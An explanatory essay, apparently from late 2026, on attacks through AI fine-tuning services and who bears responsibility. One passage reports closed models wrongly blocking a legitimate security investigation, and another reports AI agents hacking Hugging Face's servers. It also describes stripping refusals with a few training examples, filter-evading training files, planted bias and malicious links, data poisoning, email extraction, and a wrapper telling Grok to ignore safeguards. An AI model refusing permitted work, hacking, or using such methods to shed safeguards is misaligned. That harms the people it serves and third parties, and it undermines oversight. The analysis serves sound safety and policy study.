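# Who attacks whom through fine-tuning services, and who is responsible

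## Fine-tuning services, the parties involved and what a threat model is

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. A company that wants a chatbot to answer in its house style, or to sort insurance claims into its own categories, can collect examples of the answers it wants and train a general-purpose model on them. Few such companies own the specialised computers needed for this training, so fine-tuning services do it for them. The customer uploads the examples, the company offering the model runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the customised model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a self-serve fine-tuning service for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023. OpenAI reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

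Such a service also gives the customer some control over which requests the model refuses, which the model's maker otherwise decides. This can cause harm in several ways. The customer may want a model that helps with fraud. A customer with a lawful purpose may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. An outsider may slip bad examples into the training data, and people who chat with the finished product may exploit its weaknesses. The attacker, the victim and the person who might have prevented the harm differ from case to case, so any single answer to who is responsible is suspect.

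### How a fine-tuning service works

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, such as whether two common painkillers can be taken together, how to store insulin, or what to do about a missed tablet. It wants the chatbot to give short answers in plain words and to pass any question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. The steps this fictional chain takes follow the published instructions of real services.

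The pharmacy chain first assembles examples, each pairing a question with the answer it wants, usually under a standing instruction that tells the model its job. In a sample from Microsoft (2026), the standing instruction tells the model to summarise medical research, the question contains an article, and the answer contains a good abstract. The pharmacy's example might contain an instruction to be brief and careful, a question about a forgotten blood-pressure tablet, and a pharmacist's reply.

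OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at only 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. It recommends historical data, expert data and logged data as sources, and the pharmacy has all three: old emails to customers, answers its pharmacists write for the purpose, and transcripts from an earlier chatbot. The pharmacy also buys a few hundred pairs from a contractor. Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a practice known as distillation, in which case some of the pairs have no human author.

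The chain then uploads the file, picks a base model (the model as it stands before this training) and starts a training job. What happens next takes place on the provider's machines. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training measures how improbable the model finds the answers in the file. For a question x and a desired answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual measure of error, called the loss, is

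L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's parameters or weights, the very many numbers that determine its behaviour. The loss is high when the model gives the desired answer little chance. The provider's machines work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and then shift the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. They repeat this over the whole file, often several times. Many services adjust only a small add-on set of parameters, an adapter, and leave the rest of the model alone, but the principle is the same.

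This process is quick and cheap. In a sample job record in OpenAI's guide, ten passes over a tiny file took about fifteen minutes. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens. At that price, the pharmacy would have paid about $7.50 for three passes over 500 pairs of about 200 tokens each.

When an OpenAI job ends, the chain receives a name for its customised model but no copy of the model. Whenever a customer asks a question, the chain's software sends it to OpenAI's machines under that name and gets an answer back. OpenAI advises developers to keep some of their examples out of training and use them afterwards to compare the customised model with the base model. The chain then builds its product around the model. The product includes a chat window, which is the only part that website users see, as well as a log of conversations and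 perhaps a link to the stock database.

This procedure is supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind. OpenAI's companion guide, *Model optimization*, covers other methods. In direct preference optimisation, the developer supplies a good and a bad answer to each question. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a grader defined by the developer scores them, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the high-scoring ones. OpenAI suggests medical diagnosis as one use for this method. The method matters for security because it changes what someone could corrupt. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a bad grader can do as much damage as a bad training example.

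A developer could often get by without training, by writing careful instructions and including a few examples in each request. OpenAI gives four reasons to train a model anyway: training can use more examples than fit in a single request, it allows shorter and therefore cheaper requests, it keeps confidential examples out of each request, and it can bring a small model up to the level of a larger one on a narrow task. For the pharmacy, with thousands of similar questions a day, the saving might well be enough to justify training.

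### Why the training can change refusals

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists tone and structure among the selling points of fine-tuning. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to change its tone may also change which requests it refuses. A general-purpose model declines to explain how to forge a prescription because its maker trained it to decline, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers. This safety training adjusts the model's parameters, as the customer's training does, and later adjustments can undo earlier ones. The loss above measures only how closely the model's answers resemble the examples. If the pharmacy's file holds 500 friendly, direct replies and no refusals, the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse, so its earlier refusals survive only to the extent that the new adjustments happen not to affect them.

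Safety training also seems rather shallow. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites research suggesting that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows from that opening. The survey also cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction switches refusals off, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If safety training does act mainly on the first few tokens, a training file in which every answer opens helpfully directly affects the part of the answer where refusals begin.

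*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, led OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with most harmful requests. The same method worked on Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened both models' safeguards, though less. The researchers had not trained the models on the specific harmful tasks they later tested, so they inferred that fine-tuning had taught the models nothing new and had only removed the guardrails on abilities they already had. That inference matters for responsibility because it implies that the dangerous ability came from the base model's maker and that the customer released it.

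Both of those models are now old, and results vary considerably between models. When Li and colleagues tested published attacks on newer models under common conditions, some of the attacks were no longer effective. But fine-tuning on harmless examples could still weaken safety training, which is the more worrying result for an honest pharmacy.

### The parties

The provider is the company that offers the model for fine-tuning and runs the training on its own machines (in law the word can mean something else). Sometimes two companies share this role. A cloud host such as Microsoft or Amazon may rent out the machines and deal with the customer, while another company made the model. Someone who thinks a bad training job should have been stopped could then complain to either company.

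The developer is the customer who fine-tunes the model and builds a product on it, in this case the pharmacy chain. It doesn't have to be a software company, and the staff who assemble its training file may know a lot about medicines but very little about AI. The data suppliers include the contractor who sold the chain question-and-answer pairs and, less obviously, anyone else whose writing ends up in the file.

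An end user is a person who uses the developer's product but has no direct access to the fine-tuning service, such as a customer asking the chatbot about a missed tablet. Third parties can be harmed without using the chatbot themselves. Examples include a child given the wrong dose by a parent who relied on the chatbot, a patient whose name remains in the old emails that the chain used for training, and a doctor whose signature appears on a prescription that the chatbot helped somebody forge.

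One party can fill several of these roles. If the chain logs an end user's conversation and later adds it to its training file, that user becomes a data supplier, probably without knowing it. The chain may be a victim of its contractor and a danger to its customers at the same time.

### Who offers fine-tuning in December 2026

The market for fine-tuning services has changed since most of the early research was done. OpenAI is closing its service, which the Stanford researchers used. It notified developers on May 7, 2026, and from that day organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On July 2 it shut out organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs from January 6, 2027.

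Customised models keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last training jobs, and OpenAI announced that date only in October. If the pharmacy had built its chatbot on GPT-4.1, it would have had three months to find a replacement and test it on questions about medicines.

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less than they did. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, which says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage. A participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding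 down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the company was short of computing power, and Latent.Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026), a commentary from the same month, allowed that an extreme scarcity of AI chips would explain the decision. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves misuse, so the closure should not be read as a judgment that fine-tuning is too dangerous to sell.

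OpenAI's models can still be fine-tuned through Microsoft, which sets its own terms. In the blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and run the resulting models until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. For the GPT-4.1 family, Microsoft planned to end training when it retires the base model and to keep customised versions running for another year. In May 2026, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of the newer GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, a full release with restricted access. Microsoft's documentation has also listed models from other makers, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, as previews available for supervised fine-tuning.

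Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning when Sawers surveyed the market in May 2026. Customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

The newer services concentrate on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* (December 2025) announced that the company's fine-tuning service, also called Tinker, was open to everyone without a waitlist. The service started with 14 models and added more than 20 in its first year, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), and its models now range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Tinker's customers do more of the work than OpenAI's did. They write the training program, including the loss and any rewards, and the program calls Tinker to do four things: generate text, compute the direction in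 which to adjust the weights, update the weights and save the training state. Thinking Machines Lab supplies the machines and stores the saved versions.

Crusoe, a cloud company, went further in July 2026 with a service that gives customers the fine-tuned model itself. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), customers choose an open-weight model, upload a data set and receive the customised weights in a portable format, which they can run on Crusoe's machines or download and run anywhere.

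These differences determine how much a provider can know. OpenAI receives the whole training file before the job begins, and every later question to the customised model passes through its machines, so it can in principle screen the file and monitor the questions. Thinking Machines Lab receives training examples as the customer's program sends them, and doesn't need to hold a complete file in advance. Crusoe has the file, but can't see what the model does once a customer has downloaded the weights. If the pharmacy's chatbot began recommending dangerous doses in the spring, OpenAI might be able to see it in the traffic, but Crusoe could not if the chain ran the model on its own computers.

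The Stanford researchers argued in 2024 that fine-tuning services make closed models, whose parameters stay with the maker, almost as risky as open ones. OpenAI's withdrawal shrinks the part of the market where that comparison was most needed, but it doesn't necessarily mean there will be less fine-tuning. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, told his readers that a small group of specialist firms now trains models more than ever, while most engineers have given it up. Thinking Machines Lab and Crusoe describe growing demand, though both have a product to sell.

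### What a threat model is

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. To help divide responsibility, it should also specify who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, where they gain access, who is harmed, and who could have stopped the attack.

A contractor writes question-and-answer pairs for the pharmacy chain, and the maker of a herbal supplement might pay him to work its product into the answers about poor sleep and low mood. The contractor would then be carrying out the attack on the supplement maker's behalf. Both want sales and do not want to hurt anyone, and they want the chatbot to behave normally otherwise so that the arrangement lasts. The contractor knows what sort of questions the chatbot will face, but not which base model the chain will choose or how it will set up the training. His only access is through the data that the chain has bought. The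 victims are the end users who take the supplement alongside medicines it interacts badly with, and the chain, which loses their trust and may lose a lawsuit. The chain could stop him by having a pharmacist read the pairs. The provider would find the attack harder to stop, because an answer that recommends a herbal tea does not look dangerous to anyone without a pharmacist's knowledge.

The case would be different if the chain's own management had made the deal with the supplement maker. The training file could be identical, and the end users would suffer in the same way, but the chain would be the attacker and nobody inside it would have a reason to catch the problem.

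Li and colleagues build their threat model from similar parts. They describe the attacker by aims, access and knowledge. The aims include making the model misbehave on a particular cue, keeping that behaviour hidden, making it survive later training, and weakening refusals in general. Another aim is to make the model refuse harmless requests, which in a pharmacy would leave people without answers they need. The attacker's access may let them add examples to the training data, alter the model's parameters directly, publish a doctored adapter for others to download, or only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe what comes out. Knowledge covers the victim's task and data, the training set-up and the defences.

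For the defender, Li and colleagues ask what the defence is for, how much of the model the defender can inspect, and what material the defender has to work with, such as a set of known harmful requests. These questions suit a comparison of technical methods, but they leave open which party the defender is, and any division of responsibility depends on that. A pharmacy and a cloud company may both count as defenders, with very different means.

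"Vulnerability" and "risk" are often used in place of "threat", but they mean different things. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, whether or not anybody exploits it. The chain's model has a vulnerability because a few dozen examples can weaken its refusals, and this is true even if every customer is honest. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest calculation multiplies the two for each harm and adds up the results, so a rare but fatal dosing error may outweigh a common and trivial one. A threat model supplies some of what this calculation needs, but not the probabilities. An attack that works well in a laboratory may still be a small risk because hardly anyone has a motive to carry it out.

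An accident is harm that nobody sought. If the chain fine-tunes on friendly answers, and the chatbot as a result tells a frightened customer to double a dose, there is no attacker and, strictly speaking, no threat model. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define a fine-tuning attack as something an attacker does to the data, the parameters or the training interface, and use a separate term, safety alignment drift, for a model's departure from its original safety policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. Accidents still belong in any account of responsibility. The last three of the six questions apply to them almost unchanged, and an accident can lead to an attack, as when an end user discovers that the chatbot has stopped refusing and uses it to commit crimes.

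The table below sets out the principal cases. An unwitting helper is a party that contributes to the harm without knowing it.

| Case | Attacker | Entry point | Victim | Unwitting helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a tool for fraud or another crime | Malicious developer | The developer's own training file | Third parties, such as the targets of the fraud | Provider and any cloud host |
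| A developer builds a product that deceives the people who use it | Malicious developer | The developer's own training file | End users | Provider and any cloud host |
| Lawful fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals | None | An ordinary training file | End users and third parties | Careless developer, and the provider that runs the training |
| An outsider plants harmful examples | Data supplier or other outsider | Data that the developer buys or collects | Developer and end users | Developer, who uploads the data, and provider |
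| An outsider tampers with the base model or an adapter | Whoever doctors the model | The model or adapter that the developer starts from | Developer, end users and people named in the training data | Developer, and the site or host that distributes the model |
| An end user exploits a weakened chatbot | End user | The chat window | Third parties and the developer | Careless developer |
| An end user feeds bad examples to a chatbot that learns from its conversations | End user | Logged conversations | Other end users | Developer, who reuses the logs |
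| An end user draws personal details out of the chatbot | End user | The chat window | People named in the training data | Developer, who left the details in |

In every row, the provider or the developer unwittingly helps the attacker. Nearly every attack through fine-tuning therefore involves somebody other than the attacker who might have noticed it. The helper is not always to blame, since they may have had no realistic way of knowing.

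### Two confusions of terms

The word "user" is confusing in research on fine-tuning because it has more than one meaning. To most people the user of a chatbot is the person typing into it, but in writing on fine-tuning the word often means the company that does the training. The Stanford researchers call the makers of large models "developers" and the customers who fine-tune them "users", and at one point refer to "end users gaining access to fine-tuning privileges". In that usage the pharmacy chain is an end user, and there is no term for the woman asking it about her tablets. Li and colleagues use both senses in describing a single defence. The "user" uploads a training file in one sentence, and in the next "user inputs" are the questions that reach the finished model. OpenAI calls its fine-tuning customers developers in one place and users in another, and in its training files the "user"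 is whoever asks the question.

The word "users" can lead readers to mistake a finding about one party for a finding about another. The experiment behind the claim "Users can remove a model's safeguards for twenty cents" tested what a customer could do with an account at a fine-tuning service and its own training file. Someone at the pharmacy's chat window has no such access, yet the claim sounds like a warning about the public. A rule that placed duties on "users" because of that research could burden the people it was meant to protect.

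The term "data poisoning" is also ambiguous. In its narrow sense, someone other than the developer plants harmful examples in the training data without the developer's knowledge, as the bribed contractor did. Researchers also use it for a malicious developer who mixes harmful examples into their own file. Li and colleagues describe the most common form of access as one in which an attacker can inject malicious samples into the fine-tuning data but cannot touch the parameters. Their description fits both cases because it doesn't specify whose data it is. Li and colleagues do list the attacker who uploads data to a fine-tuning service as a separate type, but a reader who sees the word "poisoned" in an experiment still has to check who was supposed to have done the poisoning.

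The technical result may be the same in both cases, since training depends on the examples and not on where they came from. An experiment on mixed files can therefore be informative about both, but it cannot establish who should have checked the file. A pharmacy that has its contractor's work read before uploading it has a fair chance of catching a saboteur. A fraudster who writes their own file does not want to catch anything in it, so only the provider is in a position to check it.

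## Developers who fine-tune a model to do harm

A malicious developer fine-tunes a model to do harm or to help others do it. The developer chooses the training file and controls the finished product, so nobody on the developer's side has a reason to warn anyone. The victims may be strangers whom the developer defrauds, customers who trust the developer's product, or people whose personal details the base model learned in its original training. The provider's potential losses depend on who the victims are.

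Much of the experimental evidence comes from a single study that is now three years old. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, took the role of malicious developers using OpenAI's newly released fine-tuning service for GPT-4. They submitted several kinds of training files while OpenAI's automatic filter for harmful files was running, then questioned the resulting models. The filter rejected some files but did not stop most of their attempts.

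### A compliant assistant for the developer's own crimes

Suppose someone opens a developer account in the name of a fake online pharmacy to get a model that will help forge prescriptions and write messages persuading patients to pay for medicines that never arrive. Only the account holder will use the model. The victims are third parties: the patients, the doctors whose names appear on the forgeries, and the real pharmacies that accept them.

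Pelrine and colleagues put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning and had another copy of GPT-4 grade the answers. Under 1% of the answers got the worst grade before fine-tuning, compared with about 81% for the most compliant fine-tuned model. That result depended on phrasing the requests to invite an answer. When the researchers asked plainly, only 3.5% of the same model's answers got the worst grade. OpenAI's filter had rejected the openly harmful files, and the data used to train the most compliant model looked harmless, so an honest developer could have used it too.

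A developer can want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example from 2026. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to investigate. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. A security team with that experience might well fine-tune a model to stop refusing, and its training file could look much like a criminal's, even though the two would use the model differently.

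The provider loses control over how its own model is used. It paid to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training no longer works for this customer. The provider's machines now generate the fraudulent messages for a fee that may be only a few dollars, and if the police trace the fraud to its service, it will have to explain why it accepted the job. As long as the model stays on its machines, though, the provider may be able to detect the fraud in the traffic, and it can then close the account.

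### A trap for the developer's customers

Now suppose the pharmacy chain is real and its chatbot gives sound advice on storing insulin. Management has bought a large stock of a worthless slimming pill and trains the chatbot to recommend it to anyone who mentions their weight. The victims are the end users. They never see the base model, so they can't compare its advice with the chatbot's, and the chatbot's good answers on other subjects give them reason to trust it.

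Pelrine and colleagues built two products of this kind. One was a political chatbot trained on answers hostile to Hillary Clinton. They tested it with 20 questions about her. The original GPT-4 answered 5% of them negatively. After training on a file with 15 hostile examples, this rose to 30%, and with 30 examples to 100%. A test with Donald Trump as the target gave similar results. The researchers pointed out that the bias of the 15-example model would be particularly easy to overlook, because many of its answers were still favourable. The training did not damage the model's general abilities, so testing those abilities would not have revealed the bias.

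The other product was a coding helper that inserted a link chosen by the attacker into sample programs. A programmer who copied the code without reading it closely could download ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays. The researchers' blog post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), reports that the link appeared in two of three test answers, while their paper reports three of four. Both samples are too small to estimate a rate, but the attacker doesn't need a high rate if many people use the product.

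Such training can also have quite a narrow effect. The researchers trained another model to endorse conspiracy theories and asked it open questions about theories that were not in the training file. When they used the wording of the training questions, the share of truthful answers fell from 100% to under 7%. With different wording, the share was 60%, so a customer who asked in an unexpected way would often have got the truth.

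A dishonest developer could set some of these traps without any fine-tuning. In a separate test, Pelrine and colleagues instructed an assistant to misrepresent a neutral article about Clinton, and it did. But a provider could read such an instruction, because it is sent in plain language with the requests. This kind of attacker may choose fine-tuning mainly because it stores the bias in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it directly.

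The provider mainly loses people's trust. People who learn that a chatbot cheated them may blame the company whose model it runs on, and honest developers who use the same model may come under suspicion. The provider is also unlikely to hear about the problem, because end users complain to the pharmacy, which has a strong incentive to keep the complaints to itself.

### Personal data from the base model

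Base models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including some personal details, which they can sometimes reproduce. Safety training teaches them to refuse requests for a private person's contact details, but a developer can use fine-tuning to undo that training. For example, a pharmacy owner might want the private e-mail address of an inspector who reported the shop. The owner doesn't have the address, but the base model's training data may have included it.

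Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on a small set of examples in which it gave out e-mail addresses, then asked it for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training file. It gave at least 10 correct addresses, but 8 of the 10 were simple combinations of the person's name and a familiar domain. The other two were hard to guess, and are the best evidence that GPT-4 was recalling private information. The experiment clearly shows that the model had stopped refusing such requests, but it shows much less about how many private details the model held.

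The people named had no dealings with the developer and may never find out what happened. The company that made the base model can no longer assure them that their details are safe with it. In the other two cases, the company could at least argue that the customer brought the harmful purpose and the harmful material, but here the material comes from the company's own training data. So if a cloud host rents out another company's model, the model's maker mostly bears this loss. The patient names in the pharmacy's old e-mails are different, because the pharmacy chain itself put those into the model.

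### What remains of the service they tested

The models in these experiments should no longer be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 that the researchers trained and for all fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. The Assistants API, where they tested the biased instructions, was due to shut down on August 26. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but existing customers can still use it to train later models.

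The percentages date from 2023, so they don't show what a particular service would allow today. OpenAI was already changing its defences at the time. Pelrine and colleagues found that its filter had begun to block a training file that another research team had earlier used to break GPT-4's safeguards.

### Criminal use on record

Most of the misuse that AI companies describe in their regular reports is ordinary use of ordinary models. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. The gang behind it used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one account for OpenAI's programming interface to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and prepare status reports with a projected payout for each target. In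 internal messages, the gang claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Another group posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre and charged fraud victims a fee to recover their losses.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, that attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature commercial ones. Its example is Xanthorox, a toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. The toolkit actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

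Google's report also describes people who send Gemini huge numbers of questions to train their own models on the answers. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one such campaign. It traces these attempts to private companies and researchers, and the victim is Google, whose work they are copying.

A family of chatbots called WormGPT is the closest thing to a documented criminal case. Simonovich (2025), a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, reports in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* that the original appeared on an underground forum in June 2023 as an uncensored model. Its creator used GPT-J, an open-source model, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. Simonovich traced two later versions to Grok, xAI's commercial chatbot, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

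It is unclear whether anyone fine-tuned the two WormGPT variants built on Grok and Mixtral. TechNadu's *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* reports that their makers trained them on illicit data. But The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes Cato researchers as saying that the Grok version "appears to be a wrapper", with instructions telling Grok to ignore its safeguards. Such a wrapper requires no training. If either variant was fine-tuned, it was more likely the Mixtral one, because Mixtral's weights are open.

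None of these cases went through a provider's fine-tuning service, and Google's February report describes no such case. This is some evidence that criminals don't use these services often. Providers hold the training files, look for abuse, and publish embarrassing examples of it, so if such use were common, a few cases would probably have come out. But companies can report only what they catch, and they are most likely to miss a developer whose file looks innocent. For open-weight models, the absence of cases means very little, since nobody monitors what people train on their own computers.

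Criminals may also have little need for fine-tuning, because much of what they want is work that a model doesn't refuse. A translated love message, for example, looks the same whether or not the sender means it. Google's investigators found malware, which they call HONESTCUE, that obtains parts of its code from Gemini through requests that would look harmless to anyone who didn't know about the malware. When a model does refuse, there are easier ways around the refusal than fine-tuning. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and that the people behind it later had ChatGPT polish their status reports on the campaign. Such operations also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines.

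Even quite ambitious crimes don't seem to require training a model. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

### Whether open-weight models make the service irrelevant

A provider could argue that its fine-tuning service adds little risk, because a criminal it turns away can download an open-weight model and fine-tune that instead. This argument holds only if criminals can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the result is about as useful to them as a fine-tuned closed model, and doing the work themselves is not much harder than using a service. It also assumes that the provider is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its service.

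Criminals can almost certainly remove the safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", which refers to a technique for removing refusals. A criminal who only wants a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered.

The most careful evidence on usefulness comes from OpenAI, which tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests,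 which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The biology training had a clear effect, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. Even so, it scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it roughly matched o3. For this comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by trickery.

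Training the model to hack achieved very little. The researchers used 264 practice challenges of the kind set in hacking competitions, and the model improved only slightly on the hardest, by an amount that could be chance. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, which were poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up on promising approaches. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

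The study supports only part of the provider's argument. It confirms that an attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but it also shows that the resulting model is somewhat weaker than the best closed one. The size of that gap is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have produced a stronger model. They also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. On the other hand, the study assumed an attacker with a budget of millions and OpenAI's own methods, which is far more than an ordinary fraudster is likely to have.

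The models in that study date from mid-2025, and both closed and open-weight models have improved since. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks on its own. That is far beyond anything in OpenAI's tests of the previous summer. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but outdid two advanced closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. These general comparisons don't show how a fine-tuned open-weight model compares with a fine-tuned closed one at fraud or hacking.

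The open-weight argument depends on how open-weight models compare with the closed models that customers can fine-tune, which are often not the newest. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers work with models such as GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. A criminal in December 2026 might do better with a recent open-weight model, so the usual reply that closed models are stronger has lost much of its force at OpenAI. It has more force at Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of the newer GPT-5 but restricts who may use it. If a provider ever let any customer fine-tune a model like Mythos, the open-weight argument would fail, at least until open-weight models caught up.

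The other part of the reply is that a service includes hosting, meaning that the provider supplies the machines and keeps the finished model running. Hosting matters most for the biggest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware, and makes little difference to someone who wants a small model for writing scam messages. Few criminals could run one of the biggest models themselves, let alone train it, even if the weights are free. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker offers such models to anyone who signs up. A service that works only with open-weight models can therefore still add risk.

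Hosting also exposes criminals, because a customer of a fine-tuning service leaves payment details and training data with a company that can report the customer. Some attackers seem aware of this. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* describes a China-linked group that ran an open-source model inside its victims' own cloud systems, which left less of a trail than a commercial model would have. Thinking Machines Lab treats hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights, because the company can still monitor and stop what customers do, whereas publication is irreversible. The benefit depends on the service, however, since a customer who downloads the finished model from Crusoe escapes further monitoring.

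The premise that a provider is responsible only for the extra harm it causes is a moral claim, and a doubtful one. A pharmacist who knowingly supplies a drug dealer is still responsible even if another pharmacy would have done the same. The premise also lets everyone excuse themselves by pointing to someone else. Fine-tuning services point to open-weight models, and the makers of open-weight models point to those already published. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. Thinking Machines Lab used the same kind of comparison to justify releasing its own model, Inkling, but called the comparison "important but not sufficient".

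The argument's strength also depends on the victim. It is strongest for simple fraud against third parties, where an altered open-weight model is usually good enough. It is fairly strong for traps, since customers of the dishonest pharmacy don't know or care which model is recommending the slimming pill. It is weakest for personal data, because an address that only one closed model has memorised can't be extracted from a different model. However, models trained on many of the same web pages may have memorised some of the same things.

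### When the attacker is using a stolen account

Suppose a thief steals the password-like key that lets the honest pharmacy chain's software use its provider's models. The thief uploads a training file, produces an assistant for prescription fraud and runs it for a month. The provider's records show that the chain submitted the file, used the model and paid the bill, so the chain looks like a malicious developer even though it is one of the victims.

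The trade in such keys is well established. Google's investigators reported in February 2026 that attackers exploit weaknesses in open-source AI tools to steal keys and resell them, leaving the owners to pay for the use. In September, Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) described the theft of AI accounts and cloud computing power, known as LLMjacking, as a growing problem. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to sustain a campaign against several victims.

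These reports describe people using models through someone else's account, but none describes anyone fine-tuning a model that way. However, a stolen key with the right permissions can also start a training job. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so an attacker who isn't already one would need an established customer's account to fine-tune a model there.

Checking who the customers are, one of the more obvious precautions, does not stop a thief who uses the chain's account, because the chain passed that check honestly. If the provider suspends the account as soon as it finds the fraud assistant, it protects the thief's targets, but it may also shut down the real chatbot and leave the chain's customers without answers about their medicines. The provider could avoid this by disabling only the new model and the stolen key, if it recognises the theft in time.

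The chain may still bear some blame. If one of its programmers left the key on a public web page, that was careless, and the people the thief defrauded could reasonably complain. But the chain did not choose the training file or know it existed. A rule that treated the account holder as the author of every training job would hold the chain responsible for the thief's intentions as well as its own carelessness.

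## Developers who weaken a model by accident

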